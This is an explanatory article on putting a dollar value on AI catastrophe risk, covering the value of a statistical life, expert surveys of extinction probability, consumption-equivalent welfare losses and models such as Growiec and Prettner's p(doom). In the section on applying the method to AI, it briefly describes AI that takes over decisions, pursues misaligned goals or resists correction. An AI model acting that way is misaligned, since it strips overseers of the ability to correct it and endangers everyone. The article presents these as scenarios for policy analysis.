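# Putting a dollar value on AI catastrophe: the value of a statistical life and future generations

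## What it means to price an AI catastrophe

Pricing an AI catastrophe means putting a dollar figure on the risk that advanced AI will kill very large numbers of people. The worst case is extinction, but "catastrophe" also includes events that many people would survive. The method comes from the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and air pollution, where officials compare the cost of a rule with the dollar value of the deaths it would prevent.

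The practical need for a price arises because the gains from AI and its risks fall largely on different people. A company that trains a more capable model earns the revenue from it. If the model then helps somebody build a virus, or acts in ways that nobody can stop, the deaths fall on people all over the world, most of whom have no dealings with the company. Economists call this an external cost: harm to people outside an activity that the activity's price does not include. Good intentions inside the companies do not remove it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company, and each country, as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. A company that slowed down alone would lose earnings without reducing the risk from its rivals.

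The textbook remedy is a corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the economist Arthur Pigou. It equals the external cost of one more unit of the activity. If one more unit does $100 of harm to outsiders, a $100 tax makes producing it profitable only when it is worth more than that. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) list catastrophic risk among the external costs of AI, alongside rising electricity prices and lost jobs, and add that a tax could also pay for government oversight. Officials can measure electricity bills and lost wages, but they have no such record for extinction. No court could award damages after it either, so whoever sets the tax has to estimate the harm in advance.

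The same problem arises in setting a safety budget. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) sees "huge externalities" in what AI companies do and closes by asking whether governments should tax GPUs (the chips that most AI runs on) and spend the revenue on safety research. Without a damage figure, nobody can say how high that tax should be or how much research it should fund.

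### From a probability to a dollar figure

One identity underlies nearly all the estimates:

expected damage = (probability × people killed × value per life) + whatever one counts for people not yet born

The last term is also an expected amount, equal to the probability of extinction times the value of the future lives that extinction would rule out. Many economists set this term to zero. The identity leaves out wrecked buildings and lost output among survivors, which matter in a smaller catastrophe but not when there are no survivors. Because the first three inputs are multiplied together, a tenfold error in the probability distorts their product as much as a tenfold error in the value of a life.

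Pricing an AI catastrophe involves three quantities that can differ a lot. People often treat two of them, expected damage and the amount worth spending, as the same.

Expected damage measures a risk as it stands. Willingness to pay is the most that a person or a society would give up for a stated reduction in the risk. For small reductions, willingness to pay roughly equals the fall in expected damage. Jones multiplies a 1% risk of death by $10 million, about what US agencies use for one life, and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head (around $85,000). The money buys a better chance at all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more, so Jones spreads it over the one or two decades before the danger arrives and gets roughly 5–10% of income a year. For large risks, the multiplication no longer gives what people would pay. At a 50% risk it gives $5 million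 per person, which few people have.

The optimal amount to spend also depends on how well spending works. Suppose that removing some risk entirely would be worth $1 trillion. The first $100 billion of safety work removes half the risk, a benefit of $500 billion. The next $100 billion removes another twentieth of the original risk, a benefit of $50 billion. Only the first $100 billion is worth spending, even though removing the whole risk would be worth $1 trillion. If nobody knew how to reduce the risk at all, the right budget would be zero. Jones finds cases like this in his model when the risk is low and spending is ineffective.

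The dollar figures are based on utility, a number for how well off someone is. Marginal utility is how much one more dollar adds to it. Marginal utility shrinks as people get richer, so $1,000 changes more for someone living on $10,000 a year than for a millionaire. Economists often estimate the utility of the rest of a person's life, then divide by marginal utility to convert it to dollars. This gives a rich person's life a higher dollar value than a poor person's, because the rich person loses less well-being with each dollar given up. In Jones's calculation, $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

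Discounting gives less weight to harms that come later. Jones multiplies utility by 0.99 for each year of delay, so a catastrophe ten years away counts for about 90% of an equally bad one today, and one a century away for about 37%. Discounting therefore has little effect over a decade but a large effect on estimates that include the people of later centuries.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

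An AI catastrophe has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequencies. The estimates come from asking people, and they depend heavily on who is asked and exactly what they are asked.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and for some years their survey was the standard reference. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on the most quoted question. That question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which need not kill anyone, so the 5% cannot be used directly in an identity that counts deaths.

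The newest panel has a cleaner definition. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts gave their forecasts between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The event in question was a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median answers were:

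| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe at the threshold would kill one American in ten, or 34 million people, a loss of $340 trillion at $10 million each. Extinction would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion), counting only Americans. Applying the panel's 5% to the whole population gives an expected damage of $170 trillion, ten times the $17 trillion for a catastrophe right at the threshold.

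Other surveys use a much lower threshold. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years on the current path. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to 5. According to a University of Queensland summary (2026), "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Equating a million deaths with $100 billion implies a value of $100,000 per death. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a smaller "harm event", defined as 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, which implies $2 billion per death. Presumably neither group meant to put a value on life, but the implied values differ by a factor of 20,000, which is a decent reason to choose the value openly.

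Individual researchers, several of them inside the companies, have given higher numbers. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) collects some of them in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

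Averaging these estimates would be a mistake because they differ in time horizon and in what they assume about policy, and often in the outcome as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization, which could mean many things short of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the same problem with lists of experts' "doom" estimates, which run from effectively zero to 99.9%.

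Selection is also a problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5% when the organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a version of the 2023 question beforehand. Neither people who attend such an event nor people who choose to work on AI safety are a random sample. By contrast, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worries them most about AI, and concluded in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that extinction is not the main concern. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a researcher can put 5% on extinction and still worry most about a more immediate problem.

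*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the 2023 question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among human experts. The models learned from overlapping bodies of human writing, so their agreement probably adds little independent evidence.

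The probability also depends on what governments and companies do, so it is hard to state as a single number. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development goes at full speed and 40% if developers are required to make a documented case for safety. The difference of 35 percentage points is the useful figure for a policymaker, because it is the amount by which the policy would reduce the risk.

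Against this background, the 1% that economists often use looks low. Jones calls it "a reasonable benchmark" for the next two decades and describes the range around it, from 0% to 2%, as relatively conservative. Choosing a low number is a sound tactic because if a policy is worth its cost at 1%, readers who believe 10% will also agree, and the argument need not wait for experts to settle their differences. But 1% is not a lower bound, and it is not cautious for someone who expects slow progress. In the slow scenario of the 2026 panel, the median expert gave 1% by 2050 to an event that most of humanity could survive, so the same expert's figure for extinction can be at most 1%.

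### A policy that lowers the risk by one in a thousand

To see how each assumption affects the answer, suppose a policy, such as a testing requirement or a research program, lowers the chance of everyone's death by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the same reduction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) to explain why mathematicians should work on AI safety. He calculates that it would save more than eight million lives worldwide in expectation.

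Count only the United States for now, with 340 million people.

- Expected deaths prevented: 340 million × 0.001 = 340,000.
- Value at $10 million per life: 340,000 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion.
- Value per person: $3.4 trillion ÷ 340 million = $10,000.

At $85,000 of output per person, $3.4 trillion is about 12% of what the United States produces in a year. On these assumptions, the policy passes a cost-benefit test if it costs Americans less than $3.4 trillion.

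The "340,000" is an average over possible outcomes. Either everyone dies or, as far as this risk goes, nobody does, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 the policy doesn't change which happens. The policy's $3.4 trillion value also doesn't depend on how large the risk was to begin with. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% is worth the same as cutting it from 10% to 9.9%, so people who disagree wildly about the chance of extinction can still agree on the value of this policy. They may disagree about how hard it would be to achieve, since the first cut removes a tenth of the risk and the second only a hundredth.

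The $3.4 trillion figure is based on a value of $10 million per life. It includes only people in the US, gives no value to people not yet born, and is not discounted for delay. Later sections change these inputs one at a time, starting with the $10 million.

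## The value of a statistical life

The $10 million is a value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Without action, one of them would die on average. The VSL is the total they would pay to prevent that death, 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer: $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million.

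The VSL reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, but they often mistake it for the price of a person. Nobody in the example knows who would have died, and nobody has named a sum for which they would give up their life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, works through a version in which 100,000 people pay $100 each. It warns that the resulting $10 million is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency once proposed renaming the VSL the "value of mortality risk" and reporting it in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. In those units $10 million becomes $10, which nobody would mistake for the price of a person. The old name is still in use, and Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* still describes the VSL as "often-misunderstood".

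The risks involved are small. EPA says its rules typically lower a person's chance of dying by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. The policy in the running example lowers everyone's risk by exactly that much, which puts the reduction for each person at the top of the usual range. Much larger risks have to be treated differently.

### Where the formula comes from

Let p be a person's chance of dying, w their wealth, and u(w) their utility if they live. Set the utility of being dead at zero. Expected utility is then (1 − p) · u(w). To find how much money would make up for a slightly higher risk, hold expected utility constant, as Lashkari (2023) does in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides on Jones's paper:

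(1 − p) · u(w) = constant

Now raise p a little and let w rise to compensate. Differentiating with respect to p gives

−u(w) + (1 − p) · u′(w) · dw/dp = 0

where u′(w) is marginal utility. Rearranging,

dw/dp = u(w) / [(1 − p) · u′(w)]

and as p approaches zero,

VSL = u(w) / u′(w)

The numerator is what the person loses by dying. For example, if u(w) is the square root of w, the formula gives 2w, so someone with lifetime wealth of $5 million has a VSL of $10 million. A VSL can exceed a person's wealth because it is a rate, just as a car can travel at 60 miles an hour on a two-mile trip. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) puts typical estimates at 3 to 10 times average lifetime income or consumption.

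The factor (1 − p) matters only when the risk is large. At p = 0.5 it doubles the compensation per unit of risk, since the money is worth something only if the person survives to spend it. Setting the utility of death at zero matters at any risk, because someone who cares about leaving money to their children does not lose everything by dying. For that person, the numerator should be u(w) minus the value of the bequest.

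### Wages and surveys

Economists can't observe u(w), so they estimate the trade-off itself. One way is to look at choices in which people already weigh safety, such as which job to take or which car to buy. If one job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death and pays $1,000 more a year than an otherwise identical job, the workers who take it reveal a VSL of $10 million.

Kip Viscusi's *The Value of Life* (2004) is a good example of a wage study. Viscusi counted deaths at work from 1992 to 1997 for each combination of industry and occupation, so that a secretary at a mining company is not assigned a miner's risk, and matched them to wages from a 1997 national survey. After adjusting for other differences between workers and jobs, including nonfatal injuries, he found that the extra pay in riskier jobs implied a VSL of $4.7 million for all workers and $7.0 million for men in blue-collar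 jobs.

The method assumes that workers know the risks. If roofers believe their job is half as dangerous as it is, their extra pay compensates them only for the risk they perceive, and dividing that pay by the true risk gives a VSL half as high as it should be. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than others do, which would lower the estimate too. Publication bias raises the average published estimate, because researchers and journals are less likely to publish wage studies that find no premium for danger or a negative one. The net effect of these biases is uncertain.

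The alternative is to ask people. In *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (2002), Alan Krupnick and colleagues asked 930 residents of Hamilton, Ontario, aged 40 to 75, what they would pay each year for a product that lowered their risk of dying over the next decade by 1 in 1,000 or by 5 in 1,000. The answers implied a VSL between 1.2 and 3.8 million Canadian dollars, depending on the size of the reduction. The VSL varied this much because of scope insensitivity, the main weakness of such surveys. A reduction five times as large should be worth nearly five times as much, but respondents were willing to pay only about 1.6 times as much for it. Few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 5 in 1,000, so the researcher's choice of risk reduction partly determines the VSL.

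The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, pooled studies from 2009 to 2023 in its 2025 review, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, and found that the choice between market data and surveys made no significant difference to the estimates. Pooling does not remove publication bias, though, and the pooled figure has changed over time. The OECD's 2012 recommendation for its member countries comes to $4.6 million after adjustment to 2022 prices and incomes, while the new one, which uses newer studies and different weighting, is $7.1 million.

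### The official figures

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012 (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021, figures since updated). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). To get its central figure, HHS started with $9.0 million in 2013 dollars, the midpoint of a range in a literature review, and adjusted it for inflation and growth in earnings.

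The EPA uses the oldest evidence, 26 studies that it reviewed in the 1990s, 21 of them on wages. Its figure is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11.7 million now. The OECD recommends $8.4 million for the European Union and $8.5 million for the United States, both in 2022 dollars. The U.S. figure is about a third less than the $12.5 million that the Department of Transportation uses for the same year.

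The choice among these figures changes the value of the running example, which prevents 340,000 expected deaths in the United States:

| Source of the VSL | VSL | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kearsley (HHS), low | $6.6 million | $2.2 trillion |
| OECD, United States | $8.5 million | $2.9 trillion |
| Jones | $10 million | $3.4 trillion |
| EPA, in current dollars | $11.7 million | $4.0 trillion |
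| Kearsley (HHS), central | $14.1 million | $4.8 trillion |
| Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | $4.8 trillion |
| Kearsley (HHS), high | $21.5 million | $7.3 trillion |

The figures are in slightly different years' prices, but the differences are too small to affect the comparison. Jones's $10 million is now on the low side for a US agency, and the highest figure is a little over three times the lowest. Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary far more.

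### Income, and the charge that the VSL prices lives by wealth

Richer people pay more for safety. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%. Kearsley uses an elasticity of 1.0, so the HHS figure grows at the same rate as real earnings and reaches $15.6 million by 2035 even without inflation. The OECD also recommends 1.0 and suggests testing 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for poorer ones.

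The elasticity also connects the VSL to risk aversion, which measures how fast the benefit of an extra dollar shrinks as a person gets richer. Taking logarithms of VSL = u/u′ and differentiating gives

income elasticity = risk aversion + (consumption ÷ VSL)

Lashkari applies this to a single year of life, worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption, so the last term is about 0.17. Studies estimate the elasticity at between 0.5 and 1, which implies risk aversion between roughly 0.3 and 0.8. But economists who study financial markets and the wider economy usually put risk aversion at 2 to 5, as Martin and Pindyck note. If it is 2, doubling everyone's consumption more than quadruples the VSL, whereas at an elasticity of 1 the VSL only doubles. The choice hardly affects the value of lives today, because the VSL comes from today's data either way, but it greatly affects the value of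 lives in a future where AI has made people much richer.

An income elasticity of 1 means a person with twice the income has twice the VSL, and critics object that this prices lives by wealth. Taken literally, it would make a safety rule worth more per death prevented for airline passengers than for bus passengers, who have lower incomes on average.

The usual reply is that the VSL reflects trade-offs people make with their own money. Someone with a VSL of $2 million would pay $200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. If a regulator applies a VSL of $10 million and makes this person buy the protection for $1,000, they end up safer but, by their own judgment, $800 worse off. They might have spent the money on a better diet or a safer neighborhood. This reply is good when the people protected also pay, as car buyers do for airbags. It is much weaker for AI risk, where a company or its investors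 might pay to protect people who never bought anything from them. In that case, a poor person's low willingness to pay mostly reflects how little money they have, and doesn't show that dying would be a smaller loss to them.

Within the United States, agencies mostly avoid the problem by using one average for everybody. EPA tells its analysts to apply the same figure whatever the income of the people affected. A few high incomes pull the average up, so the rich still influence it more than a typical household does. The OECD offers a correction based on the median household, whose disposable income in the United States is about 80% of the mean. This would lower the OECD's US figure from $8.5 million to $6.8 million. An average is less useful for settling comparisons between countries, where income gaps are much wider.

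### Age and the value of a life-year

It is unclear in theory whether the VSL falls with age, because older people have fewer years to lose but often have more savings and less time to spend them. In the Ontario survey, willingness to pay fell only after about age 70. The OECD recommends no age adjustment because the evidence is too limited.

US regulators have twice tried to adjust the VSL for age and backed down. In 2003 EPA used a lower value for people over 65, the "senior discount", and met a public outcry. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the VSL for anyone under 18, to $26 million, in its sensitivity tests. It withdrew the change in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission noted that the doubling relied on just four surveys, of groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando, and that these concerned deaths from illness, while the commission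 deals mainly with dangerous products. It also objected that a person's VSL would halve on their eighteenth birthday.

Using the value of a life-year takes age into account. Kearsley starts from a 40-year-old, who can expect to live another 40.7 years. Discounted at 3% a year, those years count as 23.1, and dividing the $14.1 million VSL by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per life-year. At 7% they count as only 13.7, which gives $1.03 million. A higher discount rate raises the value of a life-year because it spreads the same VSL over fewer discounted years. Using the 3% figure, preventing the death of someone with ten discounted years left is worth $6.1 million, less than half the full VSL.

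Counting life-years instead of lives makes a big difference for air pollution, which kills mostly old people, but little for extinction, which would kill people of every age. The median American is about 39, close to the 40-year-old in the HHS calculation, so both methods give roughly the same value in the running example.

### What US agencies decided in 2025 and 2026

The VSL remains official policy in the United States, but the government now applies it less consistently. Robinson recounts that in January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a 2023 update of Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and so restored the 2003 version. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* reports that an October 2025 White House memo dropped the requirement to analyze costs and benefits before repealing rules that agencies consider "facially unlawful".

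The largest change came in January 2026, when EPA (2026) announced in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone "until the Agency is confident enough in the modeling". The agency argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It particularly criticized estimates that assign the same average benefit to every ton of pollution, wherever it comes from, and it doubted the size of health effects in places that already meet national air standards. The turbine analysis gives operators' net savings in dollars ($34–87 million at a 3% discount rate) but reports the change in nitrogen oxide pollution only in tons. Joselow (2026) reported in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* that the agency plans to do the same when it regulates industry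 more generally.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades, and that it still reports industry's costs in dollars even though those estimates are uncertain too. Hubbell used to lead EPA's work on such estimates, and Krupnick ran the Ontario survey, so both are defending methods they helped to build. Their point about costs is still strong. For the 2024 standard on fine particles, Robinson cites EPA's forecast that costs in 2032 would be about $590 million and benefits more than $22 billion. If EPA didn't monetize the benefits, the costs would be the only dollar figure in the comparison. According to Newsday, an EPA spokeswoman told reporters that "not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" health.

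The VSL remains in use elsewhere. EPA updated its guidance page two weeks after the change became public and kept the $7.4 million. The transportation and health departments both published higher values in March 2026. Economists outside government continue to calculate what EPA leaves out. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from November 2026, puts the added harm from air pollution after the repeal of vehicle and power-plant standards at about $780 billion.

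EPA's argument would apply more strongly to AI. Hundreds of millions of dollars of research link fine particles to deaths, while the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from opinion surveys. A regulator who waited for confidence in the modeling would never put a dollar value on extinction. But companies can add up what testing and delay cost them, so the costs of an AI safety rule would still be counted in dollars, and the rule would seem to have no benefits.

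## Deaths counted as lost consumption

Regulators use the VSL to turn deaths into dollars. Macroeconomists who study disasters usually estimate what percentage cut in everybody's consumption would be as bad as the deaths. This consumption-equivalent loss puts a pandemic and a depression on the same scale. It also gives willingness to pay as a share of what people have, which can't exceed 100%, whereas multiplying a VSL by a large risk can give an amount greater than what people have.

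The conversion needs a utility function that covers both being poorer and being dead. The standard one handles poverty much better than death.

### The utility function and its constant

Most macroeconomists use

u(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

where C is a year's consumption and η (the Greek letter eta) is risk aversion. Marginal utility is C^(−η), so at η = 2 doubling someone's consumption cuts the benefit of an extra dollar to a quarter. Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because a person who turns down a gamble on 10% of their consumption when poor also turns it down when rich. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the logarithm of C takes its place.

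When η is above 1, utility is negative. At η = 2, for example, it is −1/C. That is harmless for comparing two levels of consumption, since only the difference matters, but it causes trouble once somebody dies. Martin and Pindyck show this with a woman who lives for two periods and consumes 1 unit in each. With η = 2 and no discounting, each period contributes −1, for a total of −2. Now suppose she dies just before the second period. If death counts as zero utility, her total rises to −1, so dying looks like an improvement. If death counts as zero consumption, her utility is minus infinity, because −1/C falls without limit as C approaches zero, and even the tiniest risk of death is infinitely bad. (The economist Martin Weitzman's argument about climate catastrophe turns on an unbounded loss of this kind.)

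The loss from her death must be greater than 3 units of utility. A 75% cut in her second-period consumption would take utility from −1 to −4, a loss of 3, and most people would much rather live on a quarter of their consumption than die. Counting her death as a loss of one unit, the size of what the second period would have contributed, would therefore understate it.

The usual repair is to add a constant, b, and set the utility of death at zero, as Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, do:

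u(C) = b + C^(1−η) / (1−η)

Jones uses the same form in a model where research usually makes people richer but has a small chance of killing them. The constant b determines how much being alive is worth without affecting choices between consumption levels, so economists can choose it to match the evidence on the VSL. With today's average consumption set to C = 1 and η = 2, a life-year is worth u/u′ = b − 1. If a life-year is worth seven years' consumption, b must be 8, and utility reaches zero when consumption falls to an eighth of today's level.

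Martin and Pindyck get to the same eighth without a constant. They take the VSL to be s times lifetime consumption, with s = 7 as a typical estimate, and look for the fraction ε of normal consumption at which a living person would be as badly off as someone who has died:

ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

At η = 2, this is 1/8, so death is as bad as losing 87.5% of one's consumption. The two methods agree at today's consumption but diverge as people get richer. With a fixed b, the VSL rises faster than consumption, while in Martin and Pindyck's version it rises in proportion to consumption.

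If a disaster kills a share φ of the population, the equivalent permanent cut in everyone's consumption is

1 − [1 + sφ(η − 1)]^(1/(1−η))

With s = 7, this gives:

| Share of people killed | Equivalent cut, η = 2 | Equivalent cut, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5% (roughly the 1918–19 flu) | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 41% | 31% |
| 100% | 88% | 64% |

More risk-averse people, those with a higher η, would accept a smaller cut in consumption in exchange. The VSL fixes the loss from death, but a given cut in consumption hurts more when η is higher, so a smaller cut does equal harm.

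The 0.1% row covers the running example. Total welfare in this model is proportional to the number of people alive, so a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of one person in a thousand. With a VSL of $10 million, s is about 4.5 (forty years of consumption at $56,000 is $2.24 million), and the policy is worth about 0.45% of consumption. That is $250 per American per year, or $85 billion for the country. Over forty years, this adds up to the same $3.4 trillion as before, because the conversion only changes the units when the risk reduction is this small.

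### Pandemics and depressions

The conversion becomes more useful with large, repeated disasters. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* describes two kinds, each with a constant annual probability. One permanently lowers everybody's consumption by a random percentage. The other kills a random share of the population, with everyone equally likely to die, and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. The flu of 1918–19 was close to the second kind because it killed 4–5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on GDP. Willingness to pay here means the share of consumption people would give up every year, forever.

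Martin and Pindyck calibrate the model twice. In the milder version, a pandemic comes every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people, while economic contractions come every 13 years and average 12%. In the harsher one, pandemics are twice as frequent, and contractions come every three or four years but average only 5%. In both, risk aversion is 3, pure time preference is 5% a year, consumption per person grows at 2% and population at 1%, and s is 7.

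Society would give up about 10% of consumption to eliminate pandemics in the milder version and 18% in the harsher one. The figures for contractions are 23% and 31%. Even when Martin and Pindyck ignore economic risk, they estimate 5–10% for pandemics, or around $1 trillion a year for the United States in 2018. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a budget of about $8 billion that year.

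These percentages depend heavily on the VSL. Lowering s from 7 to 3 roughly halves the willingness to pay for pandemic prevention, but it is still hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Risk aversion has two opposing effects. A higher η increases the harm from economic contractions, but it also reduces the weight placed on the future, because people will be richer then and each dollar will matter less to them. In the milder version, willingness to pay falls and then rises as η increases.

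The model's losses also include descendants who are never born, because it compares the population with what it would have been without the pandemic, and that gap never closes. With pure time preference at 5%, most of the weight still falls on the first few decades. The model also assumes that survivors' consumption doesn't change, which understates losses. Martin and Pindyck, writing in July 2020, acknowledged that this was already untrue of COVID-19.

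### Why the threats can't be priced separately

Without the risk of economic contractions, the same formula gives a little over 6% for pandemics instead of 10%. Contractions make the future poorer on average, which gives future losses more weight. But removing both threats is worth about 29% of consumption, less than the 33% from adding the two separate figures.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives a simpler example. Two disasters are certain to strike on the same future date, and each will halve consumption. Today's consumption is 1, η is 2, and there is no discounting. If only one disaster were coming, people would give up 33% of consumption, now and on that date, to prevent it. If both were coming, they would give up 40% to prevent one of them. To prevent both, they would give up 60% rather than 80%, because each further cut hurts more when they have already given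 up 40%.

Suppose that preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test by itself, since 40% is more than 35%. But total utility is −5 if society prevents neither disaster, −4.62 if it prevents one, and −4.73 if it prevents both, so the best policy is to prevent only one.

This matters for AI only when the sums are large. A policy costing 0.45% of consumption hardly changes the case for preventing pandemics, but one costing 20% would change it, and an analyst who valued that policy without considering other threats could get the wrong answer.

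### Applying the method to AI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, carry this approach over to transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Their scenarios branch four times. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁, takes over the important decisions with probability p₂, and is misaligned (its goals conflict with human flourishing) with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it is not corrigible, meaning that it resists correction when those goals later turn out to be flawed. The chance of doom is then

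p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four at 50% gives 19%. An AI could cause extinction without hostility, for example by maximizing a measure of consumption that omits fresh water. The delayed route distinguishes this model from Jones's spending model, which treats the danger as a one-time risk.

If AI never arrives, or never takes over, people face no extinction risk from it. Growiec and Prettner assume consumption growth of 1.75% a year in that case. If AI takes over and stays aligned, the result is "cornucopia", with growth of perhaps 30% a year. They ask what share of consumption people in cornucopia would give up, every year forever, to be certain of staying there. The answers below use logarithmic utility (η = 1) and 30% growth:

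| Danger removed | Pure time preference 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | over 99% | 92% | 27% |
| Immediate 10% risk of extinction | 98% | 87.5% | 81% |
| Immediate 1% risk, then a 1% risk after 50 years | 52% | 25% | 18% |

For the immediate 10% risk, willingness to pay is about 70% or more at every growth rate and rate of time preference they try. With logarithmic utility, the calculation for an immediate risk p reduces to

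share given up = 1 − exp[−p × (ln C₀ + g/ρ)]

where C₀ is consumption today, g is growth and ρ is pure time preference. The published figures imply that ln C₀ is about 10.8, which is also the value of a life-year measured in years of consumption. The growth term is 0.30 ÷ 0.03 = 10, so nearly half of what people stand to lose is future riches. Those riches also make the payment easier to bear. Someone who gives up 87.5% keeps an eighth, and at 30% growth an eighth is back to today's consumption within seven years. With ordinary growth of 1.75%, the formula gives 68%. Martin and Pindyck's conversion gives 41% for a 10% risk of death at η = 2.

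So a 10% risk justifies an enormous sacrifice in either model. The 87.5% figure is high partly because of the assumption that people will soon be extremely rich. Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", but their model includes no estimate of how much risk a dollar of research removes.

The same methods value removing a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction as follows, with 340 million Americans consuming $56,000 each:

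| Assumptions | Share of consumption | US total in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million VSL, spread over 40 years | 0.45% | $85 billion |
| Martin and Pindyck, s = 7 | 0.7% | $130 billion |
| Growiec and Prettner, 1.75% growth | 1.1% | $215 billion |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth | 2.1% | $390 billion |

### What risk aversion and time preference do to the AI results

Growiec and Prettner also ask how large an immediate extinction risk a planner acting for humanity would accept to get 30% growth instead of 1.75%. With a pure time preference rate of 3%, the acceptable risk falls from 45% at η = 1 to 0.28% at η = 1.5 and about 0.001% at η = 2. They prefer η = 1.5 and conclude that the planner should almost always refuse to build such an AI unless it is nearly certain to be safe.

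Part of this drop is genuine. When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so even limitless consumption adds only a finite amount to it. But most of the drop comes from the constant. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death equal to that of consuming one unit, and they don't check the result against a VSL. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 units, presumably dollars a year, which would make life on one dollar a year exactly as bad as death. At η = 1 that does little harm. At η = 1.5 it makes a life-year worth about 430 years of consumption, or $24 million, roughly forty times the figure that US health officials use. The table shows the effect of choosing the constant so that a life-year is worth seven years' consumption instead:

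| Risk aversion | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a life-year is worth 7 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 55% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 14% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7% |

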